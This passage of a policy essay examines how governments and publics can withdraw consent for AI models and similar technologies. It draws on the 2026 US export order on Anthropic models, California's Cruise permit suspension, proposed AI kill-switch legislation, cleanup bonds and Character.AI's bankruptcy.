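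The department could reply that distillation lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities from its answers. The Harvard essay calls this reply weak because the rules do not treat giving foreigners a finished program as a release, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer the original code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a better argument, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. He considers the legal basis plausible, but one dangerous answer hardly justifies blocking every question from every foreigner.

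No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the general law that lets courts review government agencies, so Legion had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. The government lifted the controls a week later, after 18 days, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from Legion's law firm.

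Its influence lasted longer. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Officials approved a general release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls this de facto licensing, although the June executive order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal". A developer therefore has good reason to ask the government before a release, but no comparable reason to ask anyone else.

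### California's robotaxi permits

A robotaxi cannot legally carry passengers without the state's permission. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines, and the city asked the commission to suspend its decision.

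Eight days after the vote, a different state agency asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. That agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, issues the permits for driverless cars. On 24 October, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended the company's driverless permits with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown officials a video that stopped before the dragging, which Cruise denied.

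The suspension had no end date. The department told Cruise what it would have to do to get the permits back, so the company had to prove that its cars were safe. Waymo, which had done nothing wrong, kept operating.

Of the three powers, the permit comes closest to revocable consent. The state gave its consent beforehand, on published conditions, and withdrew it when it found that Cruise had broken them. But the state had also overruled San Francisco, where the cars drove, and the city had no permit of its own to suspend.

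### Would new laws give people a switch?

Current laws and bills before Congress mostly add government powers. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York has a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Neither law lets state officials or residents take a model off the market.

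In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The homeland security secretary could order them to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The government's response would have to match the severity of the incident. The shutdown power would apply in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

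Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill had not passed by late November, and he wanted Congress to adopt it before the new members took their seats (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Frazier objects that proposals of this kind leave unclear who would pull the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If that draft became law, a state might not be able to create a permit system like California's for chatbots, even if its residents wanted one.

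Affected people can sometimes go to court themselves. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal records to look for welfare fraud. Campaign groups and a trade union federation had sued in 2018, arguing that it violated the right to private life. Their case depended on a government using the system under a specific law, so it would be harder to repeat against a company's chatbot. They also had to prove a violation of rights, whereas a village or an English council can refuse a project simply because its people do not want it.

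### What do customers and developers lose?

Legion's complaint called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company also claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion survived and later dropped the suit. But Anthropic had stopped the service because the government ordered it to, and the government had no contract with Legion. Nothing in the existing powers requires anyone to compensate a customer in that position.

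After the controls ended, Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to plan for models disappearing suddenly and, among other things, to use open models that they could own. This is reasonable advice for each customer, but it makes withdrawal less effective overall, because nobody can recall open weights once customers have them. The more often governments interrupt hosted models without warning or compensation, the more customers will choose open ones.

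Developers lose revenue, and sometimes the whole business, when permission is withdrawn. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. California's suspension of Cruise's permit was one reason, along with the expense of the service and strong competition. Cruise received no compensation from the state and had little case for any, because the permit rules had always allowed a suspension. First Quantum, which had a signed contract for its mine, sought at least $20 billion from Panama. Withdrawing permission is much cheaper for a government that told the company in advance it could do so than for one that promised it would not.

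### Why mines post bonds

Someone also has to pay for the work that follows a shutdown. Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post a bond before they mine. The bond must be large enough for the government to restore the land if the company does not. A bank or insurer normally guarantees the money, so it remains available if the company goes out of business.

Some states let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up costs without an outside insurer. Three of the biggest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion in such guarantees between them. They stayed in business long enough to replace or renegotiate the guarantees, but this kind of guarantee is weakest when people need it, because it depends on the company's own finances.

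AI developers generally don't post a bond to cover the costs of a withdrawal. A bond could pay for customers to move to another service, for staff to trace and correct decisions based on a faulty system, or for an older version to keep running during a transition. If 5,000 organisations relied on a model and each needed $40,000 to replace it, the bond would be $200 million. At a fee of 2% a year, the developer would pay an insurer $4 million annually. This would be a minor expense for a leading company, but a start-up might not find an insurer, so requiring a bond from every developer could leave the market to the largest companies.

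A bond suits costs that people can estimate, such as moving customers, but it would not cover a disaster. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) look to nuclear power, where American law caps operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry. The cap makes quick payment to victims more likely but does not limit the damage. Kierans and colleagues also note that nuclear operators remain liable when poor security lets somebody else cause harm, and argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems. That would give a developer a financial reason to withdraw a dangerous model before anyone ordered it to.

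### When the company that promised is gone

Character.AI, which barred under-18s from open-ended chat in 2025, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. In early December a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

In an American bankruptcy, people with unresolved injury claims usually rank behind lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets. A buyer can often take those assets free of earlier claims. The families suing over their children's deaths may therefore recover little, while the product continues under another owner. A bond or compulsory insurance would have served them better than a claim on the company, because an outside insurer would have had to pay.

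The age limit is also vulnerable, because it was a company policy. Character.AI says the service will continue and adults' data will move to the buyer, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. That helps keep the promise, but it does not ensure that the buyer will check new users' ages as strictly, or keep the limit if it needs more customers.

Users' conversations were among the assets for sale, and 42 state attorneys general objected to selling them, according to TechSpot. The attorneys general could intervene on users' behalf, but a user who had confided in a character in 2024 had not agreed to let those chats be sold to whichever company won an auction. For withdrawal promises to survive bankruptcy, a court or regulator has to attach them to the product so that any buyer takes on the duty to keep them.

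### Would anyone build something the public could cancel?

Investors have a serious objection to a strong right of withdrawal. Suppose a data centre and the model it runs cost $100 million and would earn $15 million a year for ten years, or $150 million in total. If there is a 10% chance each year that the public cancels the project without compensation, expected earnings fall to about $88 million. Nobody would build it, even though the public would most likely have let it run for several years.

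Now suppose the public can refuse only at a renewal after five years, and the chance of refusal is 41%, the same as the chance of cancellation during the first five years in the earlier example. The first five years bring in $75 million for certain, and the expected total is about $119 million, so the project is again worth building. A fixed expiry date helps the investor by making the risk easier to plan for.

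The example leaves out interest and assumes that the project is safe for its first five years. If it turned out to be dangerous in its second year, people would need an emergency power to stop it before the renewal, on narrow grounds agreed in advance.

Drug companies already invest billions in medicines whose approval a regulator can later withdraw, but they know the grounds for withdrawal and can contest the decision. AI developers now face cancellation without those protections. Axios described the administration's AI policy in June as case-by-case interventions without clear rules, creating major uncertainty. A right of withdrawal with published conditions could make investment easier than it is under that policy.

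### Can one refusal hold everyone to ransom?

A group that can block a project can also demand payment for letting it proceed, which economists call the holdout problem. Suppose a release would bring ten regions a total gain of 100, and any one of them could stop it. An equal split would give each region 10. But each knows that its refusal would deprive the others of their gains, so each may demand more. If every region asks for 15, the demands total 150, and the release fails although all ten would have benefited.

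Governments can also hold out for concessions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration can extract them from a company that needs its approval to earn revenue. It argues that early conditions may serve the public while later ones restrict speech.

Some payments to groups with a veto compensate for real losses. The Fosen herders received money because wind turbines had taken their winter pasture, and a rule banning payments to anyone with a veto would have left them uncompensated. It would be fairer to base compensation on actual losses, using a published formula, and to have someone other than the group deciding on the project calculate the amount. A community that expected the same compensation whatever terms it demanded would have less reason to hold out.

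Fixed grounds for refusal would also make it harder to demand a ransom, since a group could not invent a safety problem and drop it for cash. But they would weaken the right to refuse, because people would have to give a reason. One compromise is to require grounds for stopping a system in the middle of its term but none when the term expires. The developer could then rely on each term, and the public could still refuse unconditionally at known times.

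### What if a government abuses the switch?

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the export order in June 2026. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of Claude, and Anthropic had sued. The defence secretary celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if such limits were lawful and necessary, the administration should have applied them to many more models.

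That does not prove a vendetta. Officials maintained that no other model matched Mythos, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But outsiders could not tell whether it was, because the government gave its reasons privately. The think tank imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly gives the governing party early access to a powerful model and withholds it from the opposition.

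It proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions only if disclosure is compulsory, courts can review the restrictions and perhaps Congress can overturn them. Anthropic called for laws that apply equally to all leading developers. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism. Anthropic benefits from such limits, but its competitors would too under an administration less friendly to them.

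The Legion case shows that review has to be fast. An emergency order could expire after, say, two weeks unless an independent panel or a judge confirms it. This would give officials more reason to hurry than an order that stayed in force until somebody overturned it. The government could show secret evidence to the reviewers in private, as it already does in some national security cases.

### Who pays for a refusal?

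Refusal harms people who would have benefited, and they are often hard to identify. Legion knew what it had lost, but a patient will never know that a better model might have helped a researcher understand their disease sooner. A withdrawal meant to reduce danger can interrupt efforts to measure it. The June order also cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was testing the models' safety.

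A withdrawal causes the least disruption when it is narrow. California suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep carrying passengers, and the American government eventually exempted selected organisations from its order on Mythos 5. Notice also reduces disruption. With six months to replace a scheduling system, a hospital can test the replacement and train its staff, but if it loses the system overnight it has to cancel appointments.

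But a notice period would keep a dangerous system running for six more months. Long notice makes sense when people withdraw because they dislike what a system has done to their schools or jobs, but not when the system is helping someone attack a power grid. Whoever decides which case applies has much of the power, even if someone else formally holds the right to withdraw. This is another reason to let someone outside both the company and the government check that the grounds for declaring an emergency are met.
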